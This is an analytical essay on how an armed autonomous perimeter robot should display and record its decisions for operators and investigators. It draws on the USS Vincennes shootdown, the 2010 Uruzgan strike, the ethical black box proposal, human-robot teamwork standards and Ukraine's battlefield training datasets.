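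With a human in the loop, the robot stops and requests approval before it fires. At that moment, the operator needs to see all the grounds for the decision together, including the picture, the identification and how doubtful it is, the rule that applies, and anything the robot could not check. She also needs to know whether her approval will permit a single shot or let the robot go on firing until the figure stops moving. If she takes twenty seconds to decide and the figure turns back in the meantime, she needs to know whether her approval still counts. She should also see the risk of waiting, in case the figure is an attacker. Since the robot holds its fire, she has time to ask for more information, so the list of things a user can request suits her position best. Between requests for approval, she needs little from the gun except confirmation that it is locked.

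A robot with a human on the loop does not wait for her approval before it fires, so its display has to alert her when there is something to judge, without waiting for her to ask. In the earlier example, the robot gave the operator twelve seconds' warning, starting when its conditions for firing were met. But its software had already classified the figure as a person at 300 metres, and at walking pace he would take about 140 seconds to cover the next 200 metres. An alert at 300 metres would have given her over two minutes to finish her telephone call and study the picture. The drawback is that she would also get more warnings about people who turn round and leave.

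She also needs to know what the robot will do next and how long she has to stop it. The countdown should show how long she has to send the stop command. Because the announcement and the command each take a second to travel, a countdown that would otherwise appear on her screen at 12 should start at 10. The time left may be the most important number on the screen when an override has a deadline. Barnes and colleagues describe such a deadline in missile defence, where an operator can override the automation until a critical moment, after which the defences act automatically.

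The operator also needs to be told when the robot's mode or radio link changes, because either can alter her position in or on the loop. If the Patriot tactical director's display in 2003 had shown that his batteries were in automatic mode and that bringing a launcher to "ready" would release a missile, he might have given a different order.

Some errors trigger no warning. Theodorou and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which a robot alerted people only when its own software classified its behaviour as abnormal. They point out that a robot may not detect its own misbehaviour. If the perimeter robot's classifier mistakes a staff for a rifle with 99 per cent confidence, its software will find nothing abnormal to report. So an operator on the loop needs to see the grounds for the shot, much as she would in the loop, but she has to absorb them in the four seconds that the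 earlier example allowed for understanding the picture, unless an early warning gives her longer.

### What soldiers and standards ask for

Van Bossuyt, Mesmer and Weger (2019), in *Autonomous systems adoption challenges and requirements management solutions*, planned to find out how US service members and others in the Department of Defense perceived autonomous systems, early enough to influence the requirements for new ones. The team interviewed 47 active-duty military students, mostly with open-ended questions, and coded the transcripts.

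*Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, a news release from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), reports that transparency was the most critical of three factors contributing to acceptance, ahead of usefulness and ease of use. Lisa Matsuyama, lead author of the paper described in the release, said operators wanted to understand what a system could do, why they were using it and why it was needed.

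The abstract of the journal paper on the 47 interviews, by Weger, Matsuyama and five colleagues, lists ease of use and reliability as the significant factors, regardless of the level of automation. It does not include transparency among them. The release describes a paper with a different lead author, so the two papers may report separate analyses of the same interviews.

Neither result settles what a console should display. The students said what would make them accept autonomous systems in general, but they didn't try out any displays. UAH also reports that a statistical test found no significant differences between service branches, which Matsuyama takes to mean that the branches agreed. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because the branches had only 47 people between them.

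Technical standards are more specific. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers into 21 types. It then tests the scheme on another 448 requirements from 19 sources, including 58 requirements from two sources on defence and security.

Several NASA and US aviation requirements match what an operator on the loop needs. A NASA standard requires systems to show their present state and projected future state, including failures, declining performance and the uncertainty of the projection. It also requires notice of mode changes in safety-critical operations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires systems to indicate whether the person or the machine should perform a given operation at a given time. For the perimeter robot, a line reading "fires unless you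 stop it" or "waits for your approval" would do. The FAA also recommends that early warnings of failure allow for the time users need to adjust. Announcing the figure at 300 metres follows the same reasoning. American aviation regulations require warnings to reach at least two senses. Under such a rule, an operator on the telephone who missed a tone might still notice a flashing light.

Some of NASA's requirements for decision aids also suit an operator in the loop. An aid must explain its advice and the consequences of possible actions, and notify the operator when a problem is beyond the aid's capability.

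This last requirement is rare. Only three of the first 361 requirements, and none of the later 448, call for notice that a decision aid has reached its limits, while 35 in the first set and 40 in the second call for making the system's status visible. Among the 58 defence and security requirements, Mavridou and colleagues found eight on status, four on explaining decisions, two on mode changes and one on override or shut-down, but none on recovery from failure. Two documents are a poor guide to military practice as a whole, and how often a requirement appears need not reflect how much an operator depends on it. But requirements for failure, restart and handover were scarce across all the fields in the second set, and Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap. They add that their scheme does not fully cover the need to anticipate a shift in authority, such as when a failing link will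 take an operator off the loop.

### What training can and cannot replace

Much of what these lists contain stays the same from one night to the next, so an operator can learn the robot's capabilities, purpose and firing rules before she sits down at the console. The screen can then show "rule 4" instead of a whole sentence. Most of what the interviewed students wanted to know, such as why they were using a system, also belongs in this preparation. Practice should help her find the stop button quickly and recognise familiar patterns in a thermal picture. A professional therefore needs less explanation on the screen than a lay user, which leaves more room for information about what is happening now.

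Training cannot give her that current information. She may have learned that the classifier is right nine times out of ten, but she cannot tell from that whether it is right this time. After a hot day, stones along the fence may still be nearly as warm as a person, and the average she learned would then mislead her. This is a good reason to measure reliability constantly, as Theodorou and colleagues recommended in 2017.

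Training cannot remove the limits of perception either. A robot of the kind Theodorou and colleagues describe may call on elements of its plan thousands of times a minute. At three thousand a minute, an operator would have to follow fifty separate calls every second, which no course can teach.

Operators also differ after training. Barnes and colleagues report that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's own attention affected results throughout the laboratory's studies of people supervising robots. They conclude that training and decision support should suit individual aptitudes and experience. This is awkward in a control room, where operators may share a console across shifts. If each arranges the screen to suit herself, whoever takes over during an alert may have to search for the stop button.

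Long, dull watches are still a problem, and Mavridou and colleagues want requirements for monitoring operators to cover boredom as well as overload. They found only 15 requirements for monitoring human performance among the later 448, and just one came from defence and security. If a sensor at the console detected that nobody was looking at the screen, the perimeter robot could stop its countdown and wait for approval, which would put the operator back in the loop. Waiting for approval would be a sensible default for a robot guarding a fence, but it would be dangerous when a missile is incoming.

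## Why record as much of a high-risk robot's behaviour as possible?

The 2016 argument for recording as much of a military robot's behaviour as possible is easier to defend than the argument for displaying it, because people studying a recording are not limited to twelve seconds. Investigators, lawyers, engineers, instructors and developers training the next classifier may all use the recording, and each group needs different data.

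### What the tapes from the USS Vincennes showed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but it was not a robot, and the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves. The captain had to turn a key before the missiles could launch, so by the do-nothing test he was in the loop.

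The Defense Department at first said that the cruiser Vincennes had reported the airliner descending towards it in a possible attack. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, citing unnamed officials, said that radars on two nearby frigates had shown the airliner flying level or climbing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that one of those frigates had never picked up the airliner on radar. The other frigate's crew supported the account of a climb, but only the Vincennes could provide data tapes.

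Technicians at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted a second-by-second account from the cruiser's tapes. It showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The tapes also held the altitudes transmitted by the airliner's own transponder, and these rose steadily too.

Several crew members remembered the airliner descending. One console operator remembered it at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away and told the investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The tapes show that it was at almost 13,000 feet at that range. Another man also remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling towards the sea.

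The sailor who kept reporting the descent had a readout that should have shown a climb. The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded from their work that he may have been so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. They also thought he might have confused range with altitude on his readout, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. They relied on testimony for what people had said on the ship's internal circuits, and a recording would probably have settled the question.

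The tapes also helped to explain why the crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. One operator's equipment had briefly shown an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The recorded data indicated that he had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost ninety seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but his equipment kept reading replies from around the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. However, the investigators could not reconstruct any console actions by the captain, who decided to fire, or by two of his senior officers, because they had no way to extract data from the display system those men used.

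### Who needs which data?

To find the cause of an accident, an investigator has to put sensor readings, classifications, commands and faults in the right order. Suppose the perimeter robot shoots the shepherd while its operator is on the loop. The investigator will want the thermal picture, the list of friendly patrols that the software consulted, the state of the radio link and the time when any stop command arrived. The clocks on the robot and the console also need to agree. If the robot's clock runs two seconds behind the console's, a shot fired just after the operator pressed stop can appear in the log as fired before.

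To divide responsibility among the operator, her commander and the maker, investigators need evidence of what each knew and could have done. The operator's part depends on what her screen displayed and which buttons she pressed. For the commander, the record has to include the robot's mode, the firing rules, who set them and how many robots he gave her to watch. The maker's part depends on documents that aren't stored on the robot, such as test results showing that the classifier sometimes confuses a staff with a rifle, but the robot's log can identify the software version so that investigators request the right results.

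Even a good record may leave people disagreeing about blame. The US Department of Defense's published file on the Vincennes inquiry shows that senior officials who had the same tapes disagreed. After the inquiry, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, censured the officer who had passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own readout. Crist thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had settled the captain's decision, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn.

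Whether force was lawful depends largely on what the person deciding could reasonably have believed at the time. The inquiry found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted within his rules of engagement on the information presented to him, although some of it was false. Rules of engagement are military orders, not law, but lawyers applying the law of armed conflict also consider the information a commander had. A lawyer examining the shepherd's death would therefore want the 70 per cent estimate as the operator saw it, the warning the robot played, and any sign of other civilians nearby. If the operator never looked up from her telephone call, she had no belief about the shepherd, and the lawyer would have to ask what the commander knew when he allowed the robot to fire unless somebody stopped it.

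Engineers can learn a lot from one accident about how to correct a fault. The Vincennes investigators recommended looking at a way to make the identification equipment follow the aircraft an operator had selected. They also recommended looking at adding altitude to the large screens, which could not display it in real time. But to find out how often a fault occurs, engineers also need recordings from nights when nothing happened. Suppose 200 people approach the fence in a year and the robot classifies twelve of them as armed. If it keeps only those twelve recordings, engineers can look for false alarms but can't find a man with a rifle whom the robot classified as unarmed.

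Instructors need to replay an event as the operator experienced it, with her screen, the voices in the room and the original timing. Two months before the shooting, the crew of the Vincennes used information from the ship's large screens to reconstruct an exercise off the Philippines. The reconstruction showed how many other aircraft they had needed to tell apart from the attackers. A list of the robot's decisions would not help much, because trainees have to practise judging the situation as the operator saw it.

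### Why not choose the important data in advance?

Nobody knows before an accident which data an inquiry will need. A designer choosing what to store on the Vincennes would surely have included altitude, but might well have left out how long each operator kept an aircraft selected, which supplied the most likely explanation for the false identification. There is no agreed list for robots either. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, by Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, proposed experiments to find out what a robot's recorder would have to store for accident investigators.

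Engineers also cannot repeat a rare event to collect data the designer did not record. They can send an actor along the fence with a staff, but they cannot recreate the same warmth in the stones, the same angle of the staff and the same operator on the telephone. They can rerun the software in a simulation, but only as faithfully as the recording allows. An unnecessary reading takes up only a few bytes, but without a necessary one engineers may not find the cause, and the fault may remain in every other robot of the same type.

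This reasoning justifies storing a lot of data, but the data may be hard to use. A robot that logs fifty decisions a second produces 600 entries in a twelve-second countdown, which an investigator could read in a day. Over a twelve-hour night, it produces 2.16 million. Without accurate times and consistent labels, an investigator may not find the entries that matter.

### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Winfield went further in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), writing that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without such a recorder.

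*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots designed to interact with people, such as small humanoids, and not for weapons. The recorder holds one record identifying the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, an index, and as many records of operational data as its memory allows. The operational data can include the position ordered for each motor and the position it reached, sensor readings, sound clips, still pictures, the user's commands, the robot's replies, and each decision with an optional reason. Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional, presumably because robots differ, so a recorder could comply with the draft while storing little more than the time.

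The draft's suggested defaults are to record motor movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera picture every ten seconds or less often, and commands when they occur. These intervals may suit a slow indoor robot. But during the perimeter robot's twelve-second countdown, they would produce about six sets of readings and one or two pictures, and the shepherd could turn round between pictures. An armed robot needs much shorter intervals, at least from the moment it detects a person.

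When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest ones. After a shooting, somebody would have to remove the recorder or copy its contents before new records replaced those of the shooting.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues also suggest that the robot could answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but they concede that it would have to read its own recorder, which conflicts with this rule. Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who altered a record could compute a new checksum to match. A recording that might decide a criminal trial would need a digital signature, which a forger cannot produce without a secret key. The draft does not cover hardware,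 so it specifies no crash-resistant case like that of an aircraft recorder.

Flight recorders have had longer to develop than ethical black boxes. They appeared on larger aircraft in 1958 and at first stored navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. The main difference is that an ethical black box covers decisions made by a robot instead of a pilot. Investigators can question a surviving pilot or listen to what was said in the cockpit, but a robot's decision leaves no trace unless its software records it.

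### Why a neural network's log may not explain its choice

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if a recorder stored the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning before an accident, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision. This is plausible for software that follows explicit rules. If the perimeter robot's log reads "person, armed, warned, inside 100 metres, fire", anyone can follow the steps and trace the shepherd's death to the "armed" classification.

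That word came from a neural network, which works differently. The network receives the thermal picture as a grid of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes them through many more layers that do the same. A typical network has millions of weights, which a program adjusted gradually during training to reduce the network's errors on example pictures. Usually no single weight stands for a rifle. The log shows that this picture went in and "70 per cent rifle" came out, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the staff, the way the man held it or a warm fence post behind him.

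An investigator can learn more by experimenting. Suppose he feeds the same picture to the same version of the network and gets 70 per cent again, then covers the fence post and gets 30. He now knows that the post mattered in this picture. To find out why training produced that dependence, or whether other posts have the same effect, he would need the training pictures and many more trials. Storing the output of every layer would give him more numbers, but few would have an obvious meaning, and current methods for interpreting them give only partial answers.

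For the experiment, the robot has to store the exact picture the network received, because ordinary video compression discards small details that may have affected the result. It also has to store the version of the network and anything the software carried over from earlier pictures, such as its estimate of the man's path.

### How much data would the perimeter robot produce?

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has four cameras, each producing compressed video at 8 megabits (one megabyte) a second. Each camera then produces 3.6 gigabytes an hour, and the four together produce 14.4 gigabytes. If the robot also logs 50 decisions a second at 200 bytes each, the log grows by 10 kilobytes a second, or 36 megabytes an hour.

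| | Video from four cameras | Decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 32 Mbit/s | 0.08 Mbit/s |
| One hour | 14.4 GB | 36 MB |
| One day | 346 GB | 864 MB |
| Time to send one hour's data at 2 Mbit/s | 16 hours | 2.4 minutes |

The video takes up 400 times as much space as the log. A year of the log takes up 315 gigabytes, less than one day of video. A radio link of 2 megabits a second could carry the log live using 4 per cent of its capacity, but could carry at most a sixteenth of the video. The robot would therefore have to keep most of the video on board. If an explosion destroyed the robot, headquarters would know that the software had reported a rifle but might have no picture to check this against.

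### What recording costs

Storage is probably the easiest requirement to meet. At these rates, a four-terabyte drive holds more than eleven days of video, and the robot can then overwrite the oldest, except for the minutes around any shot. Deciding what else to protect is harder. If the software protects only events it classifies as unusual, it will erase the mistakes it failed to detect. A simple precaution is to keep everything from the first detection of a person until that person leaves.

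Transmitting the recording could reveal the robot's position to anyone with a direction finder. Storing it on board and unloading it by cable avoids this, but the recording may be lost with the robot. An operator in or on the loop by radio already needs the robot to transmit, at least when it has something to report, and the small decision log adds little data to a video signal. The risk of revealing the robot's position is a stronger objection when the robot would otherwise transmit nothing for hours.

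An enemy who captures the robot might learn from its recorder where it patrols, how its operators respond and which shapes its classifier misses. Encrypting each record with a public key and keeping the private key at headquarters can largely prevent this, because the robot then does not carry the key needed to read its past recordings. The enemy could still study the classifier, which the robot must carry to work. A recorder that erases itself when someone opens it would also protect the data, but it could destroy the evidence after an ordinary accident.

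Secrecy can also keep records from the people who are supposed to examine them. The Vincennes investigators had access to classified material, but the report as published by the US Department of Defense omits most of the rules of engagement and many timeline entries, so outsiders cannot fully check the finding that the captain followed those rules. Armed forces could give investigators from outside the unit security clearance and the right to copy the original recordings. They could also publish a fuller version of the report once the tactics are out of date, though these measures would satisfy a court more easily than the families of the dead.

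Operators may dislike a system that stores every button they press. A commander could also use data from the operator monitoring that Mavridou and colleagues discuss to discipline them. An operator who expects this may take extra time to look thorough when she has almost none to spare. Civil aviation tries to reduce such fears by separating safety investigations from questions of blame. A military force could do the same for near misses and training, but it could not promise never to use the data against an operator, since assigning responsibility is one reason for keeping it. The data may also clear her, for example by showing that an alert she missed reached her console nine seconds late.

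### Ukraine's combat recordings

To train a better classifier, developers need pictures labelled to show which long objects were rifles and which were staffs. Ukraine has been collecting such material during its war with Russia. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply pictures of vehicles, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of the data comes through DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform that holds five million annotated frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

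A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, uses software from the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones. Companies use these images to develop software for detecting and intercepting such targets. Developers must pass a security check to get access. More than 100 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

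Recording drone footage is much easier than finding people to label it, and the raw recordings are far larger than the annotated sets. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* put the total in the millions of hours, whereas five million annotated frames, at 25 frames a second, would make only about 56 hours of video. In June, Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that Enabled Intelligence would train models on 500,000 hours. At 8 megabits a second, that footage would fill 1.8 million gigabytes, and one person watching day and night would need 57 years to see it all.

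Antoniuk reports the ministry's claim that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the systems mistake something else for a target, which would matter most to the shepherd.

Ukraine has also used the data to strengthen its alliances. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called it one of the country's "cards", and in March 2026 he offered allies access through a platform intended to let them train models without receiving sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Ukraine reached agreements with Germany in April and Britain in August. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainians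 anonymise the data and delay its release to avoid endangering people still fighting. British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the underlying dataset.

The first product of the British agreement should guard a defence site against protesters and people gathering intelligence, and British officials have mentioned airports and prisons as possible later sites. This is close to the perimeter robot's job, but the people approaching a British fence will be very different from those in the recordings. A figure carrying a long object in a combat zone is often a soldier, but outside a British base it may be a protester with a placard. Developers would need local recordings to find out how accurate the classifier is there.

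Ukraine's precautions suit developers, who do not need to know which unit filmed a tank or on what day. But an armed force that shares anonymised copies still has to keep the originals, because an investigator needs those details to find out who approved a particular shot.

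## Why not show the operator everything that is recorded?

Displaying a robot's behaviour can take a lot of the operator's attention, while recording it takes almost none. Designers can add a drive to store more data, but they cannot increase how much one person can look at and think about. They could add a second person, but the two would then have to keep each other informed, which also takes attention. The operator has the least attention to spare when several things happen at once, which is also when there is most to report about the robot.

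Displaying everything can make the robot harder to use, as Theodorou and colleagues warned. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which limiting information may lighten an operator's mental load but seems to reduce transparency. If transparency is what an operator can find out in the time she has, limiting information may not reduce it for someone with twelve seconds, because she is unlikely to reach a fact on line 40 of her screen.

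### What "usable" means

The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as how far particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes much the same definition from a companion standard. Because the definition includes the user, the goal and the context, a screen that is usable for an investigator with a month to study it might be useless to the operator at ten past two in the morning.

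Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goal. For the perimeter robot's operator, that means stopping wrong shots without stopping justified ones. Suppose the software has not updated its list of friendly patrols since 6 p.m., and a warning about this is one of 24 lines on her screen. If she reads from the top at two seconds a line, and the warning is equally likely to be on any line, she will need 25 seconds on average to find it. If the screen had only six lines, she would need seven seconds on average.

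Efficiency is the result relative to the time and effort it took. If an operator reads for forty seconds to reach the same conclusion she could have drawn from the camera picture in four, she will tire sooner and can supervise fewer robots.

An operator's satisfaction matters even with a weapon, because an operator who finds her console exhausting will look for ways around it, such as silencing the tones or enlarging the camera picture until it covers everything else. The designers then no longer know what she sees, although they may have relied on her seeing a particular warning.

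### A hundred hours to read one hour

The perimeter robot's decision log grows by 50 entries a second. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator takes two seconds to read each entry.

| Part of the log | Entries | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-second countdown | 600 | 20 minutes |
| One hour | 180,000 | 100 hours |
| Twelve-hour night | 2.16 million | 50 days, without sleep |

In a minute, an operator would read 30 entries, which cover the first 0.6 seconds of the log. To keep up, she could be shown at most one entry in a hundred, and even then she would have no time to do anything except read.

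A sensible console would not scroll the raw log, and the calculation applies much less to pictures, which people do not read line by line. A thermal image of 640 by 480 points contains more than 300,000 measurements, yet an operator may spot a person in it almost at once. But the robot has four cameras, and she can study only one picture at a time. A picture also does not show which rule the software is applying or how old its patrol list is, so someone still has to decide which of these facts to put beside it.

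### How extra information can mislead

Reading leaves the operator less time to intervene. In the earlier example of a twelve-second warning, the operator's stop command reached the robot at second 11. If she had read one more line that took two seconds, the command would have arrived at second 13, after the shot, even if that line had persuaded her to stop it. UNIDIR raises a similar problem with software that explains its decisions, because reviewing an explanation in intense combat may add to the operator's workload.

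Too many alarms can also lead the operator to ignore the one that matters. A designer can usually justify each alarm separately, because somebody might need it one day. Suppose the perimeter robot raises 40 alarms a night, and one a month concerns a real danger. An operator who ignores them all will be right 1,199 times out of 1,200. Even a diligent operator can fall into this habit, because ignoring the alarms does no harm on nearly every night.

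Detail can also make a doubtful conclusion look reliable. UNIDIR warns that explanations may persuade people when they should check further. In its example, a console shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether that is enough to attack and what the other 13 per cent means. UNIDIR also asks whether the console should present the figure as certainty or uncertainty.

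The perimeter robot's 70 per cent is also ambiguous. It could mean that seven in ten similar objects turned out to be rifles in tests, or it could be a neural network score that nobody has checked against results. Displaying it as 70.3 would not make it more reliable. The screen might also read "hostile approach", "threat high" and "rule 4 satisfied", although the software derived all three from the same uncertain rifle identification. The operator could then think she had four pieces of evidence when she had only one.

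Manufacturers may have a reason to crowd the screen anyway. If an accident happens after a warning appeared somewhere on it, they can argue that the operator had the information. UNIDIR worries that the operator of a fully transparent system might bear all the blame for an error. A fair investigator would need to know how long the warning was visible and what else the operator had to attend to.

### The Uruzgan strike of 2010

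On 21 February 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles carrying civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A Predator drone had been following them for hours. The US military's summary of its investigation, DVIDS's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), which draws on the investigation's transcripts, gives an American count of 15 or 16 dead and a village elders' count of 23.

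The Predator, which its crew flew remotely from Nevada, did not fire. The commander of a Special Forces team on the ground authorised the strike, so a human was in the loop. His team had landed near the village of Khod at three in the morning to look for a Taliban explosives factory, and intercepted radio messages had called on fighters to prepare an attack. A gunship's crew then noticed three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. At 5.31 the gunship's commander warned that without a fire mission he had fuel for five more minutes at most, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. After the gunship left, the Predator was the only aircraft watching the vehicles.

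*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, 2011) lists four groups that tracked the convoy: the drone crew, video analysts in Florida, the gunship's crew and the team on the ground. A special operations headquarters in Kandahar also received the video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how the analysts' conclusions reached the drone crew's intelligence coordinator as typed chat messages. The drone crew radioed what they saw to an air controller beside the ground commander. An observation made in Florida could therefore pass through the drone crew in Nevada before it reached the commander in Afghanistan who had to decide.

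The analysts reported children near the vehicles. The crew disputed this more than once, and after discussion with the controller the children were described as "adolescents". The controller remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The crew thought they had seen three rifles, and the analysts agreed.

Meanwhile the vehicles had turned west, away from the village, and the crew interpreted the turn as a flanking manoeuvre. When the helicopters arrived at 8.46, the vehicles had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod. Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25 minutes. Nobody found any weapons. Holder writes that the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and that they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

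According to the military's summary, the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down information that the convoy might not be an attacking force. The investigation called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The summary also faulted command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation and give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. It does not mention information overload, although the crew had to control a drone, watch its video, listen to the radio and deal with chat messages for hours. A statement from the US Air Force (2010) mentions problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

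Overload does not explain very well what happened to the reports of children. An overloaded crew might have missed the reports, but this crew noticed them and argued about them, and did not face a twelve-second countdown. Holder's explanation is that the crew had decided a strike was desirable and so concentrated on what the rules required for one, namely weapons, men of fighting age and movements that could count as hostile. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as confirmation that they were the enemy. Holder does not claim that the crew knew they were watching civilians, and he concedes that a single case cannot show how common such reasoning is.

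Overload may still have contributed. A crew busy with several streams of information might have found it harder to connect the reports of children with three hours of driving away from the village. The summary does not establish this or rule it out.

The ground commander, by contrast, did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going, according to DVIDS. Hours of video had reached Nevada, Florida and Kandahar, but he did not know that the vehicles were 21 km from Khod and heading west, which would have fitted on one line. Sending him all the video might not have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which mentions the Uruzgan strike in its account of a later one, notes that video can prompt commanders to decide before they fully understand what they are seeing.

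The recording was much more useful to the investigators than the live information had been to the commander. Their transcript of about five hours of conversation runs to 76 pages. Someone can read it in an afternoon and compare a remark made at 5.40 with what the vehicles did three hours later. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew.

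### Are professionals exempt?

Training helps operators read crowded displays, though it evidently did not stop the professionals watching the convoy from misreading it. An experienced operator recognises familiar patterns faster and knows what she can skip. Even if she could read an entry in a fifth of a second instead of two seconds, an hour of the perimeter robot's log would still take her ten hours to read, rather than a hundred. Most of her advantage therefore has to come from skipping entries, which is safe only if she can tell in advance that they do not matter.

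Predator accidents showed that trained crews could lose track of important information. In a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributed 83 per cent of then-recent accidents to human error. The main problems included channelled attention (concentrating on one thing and neglecting the rest), gaps in skill and poor crew coordination. The figures are nearly twenty years old, and the 83 per cent covers all human errors, so it does not show how often attention was to blame.

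UNIDIR says that error rates rise the longer people spend on repetitive or supervisory work, even when they have been carefully selected and trained. Experience can also hinder operators when their unit receives a new console, because they tend to fall back on what they know of the old one. In the month of the Uruzgan strike, Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010) reported that Major General Bradley Heithold, who commanded the Air Force's intelligence and surveillance, considered automation essential to managing the flood of data. His service already had trained analysts, but he was asking industry for software to sort the data as well.

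Professionals can also resent a display that withholds what they need. UNIDIR describes studies in which reconnaissance drone operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared much more about pointing the camera where the mission required than about controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers responded by working on consoles without direct control of those movements. An engineer simplifying the console without asking the operators might have kept the flight controls, which look essential in an aircraft, and automated the camera. UNIDIR says consoles traditionally reflected what engineers considered important, and that designers began to move away from this approach in the 1980s.

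### What a simple display can hide

A display can also show too little. If moisture condenses on the perimeter robot's thermal lens, the software finds no warm shapes and the console reads "no persons detected", just as it would if nobody were there. An operator looking at the thermal image would see a grey blur and realise that the robot could not detect people. The message alone does not reveal this fault, which the operator is there to catch, because the software that produces it relies on the same blurred image.

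A filter meant to show only important entries can fail in the same way. If it relies on the robot's classifier to judge importance, it will hide a man whom the classifier has mistaken for a deer. Even if the filter shows 99 of every 100 entries that matter, the operator cannot see the one it leaves out or tell that it is missing. A crowded screen showing every entry would give her at least a small chance of noticing it.

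UNIDIR warns that demands for "clear" or "readily understandable" interfaces may lead designers to aim for simplicity. It reports that many specialists reject the idea that a well-designed interface can make a complex weapon manageable, because they think it only hides the complexity. That seems too pessimistic about some kinds of information. If an arrow on a map replaces a column of sixty compass bearings, the operator loses almost nothing she needs. The specialists have a stronger case when the robot's own behaviour is complex. If the robot starts acting without approval when its radio link weakens, and the screen doesn't show this, the operator will believe that the robot will wait for her.

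UNIDIR cites the USS Vincennes as an example of an overly complex and inadequate display. The crew may have had too much information overall, but the ship's large screens left out altitude. If the screens had shown the airliner climbing, somebody might have questioned the reports that it was descending.

Simplified displays can also prevent operators from learning how the robot behaves. If the perimeter robot's operator has seen only "armed" or "unarmed" for six months, she does not know that the classifier often switches between the two when a man turns sideways, and she may first discover this during a twelve-second countdown. UNIDIR considers it a fundamental requirement that operators understand a system's behaviour and limits before they use it. Operators can gain some of this understanding by replaying recordings in training. The operator could also study the raw picture and the changing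 scores during quiet night shifts, when she has attention to spare and may otherwise struggle to stay alert.

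## What have experiments found about showing operators more?

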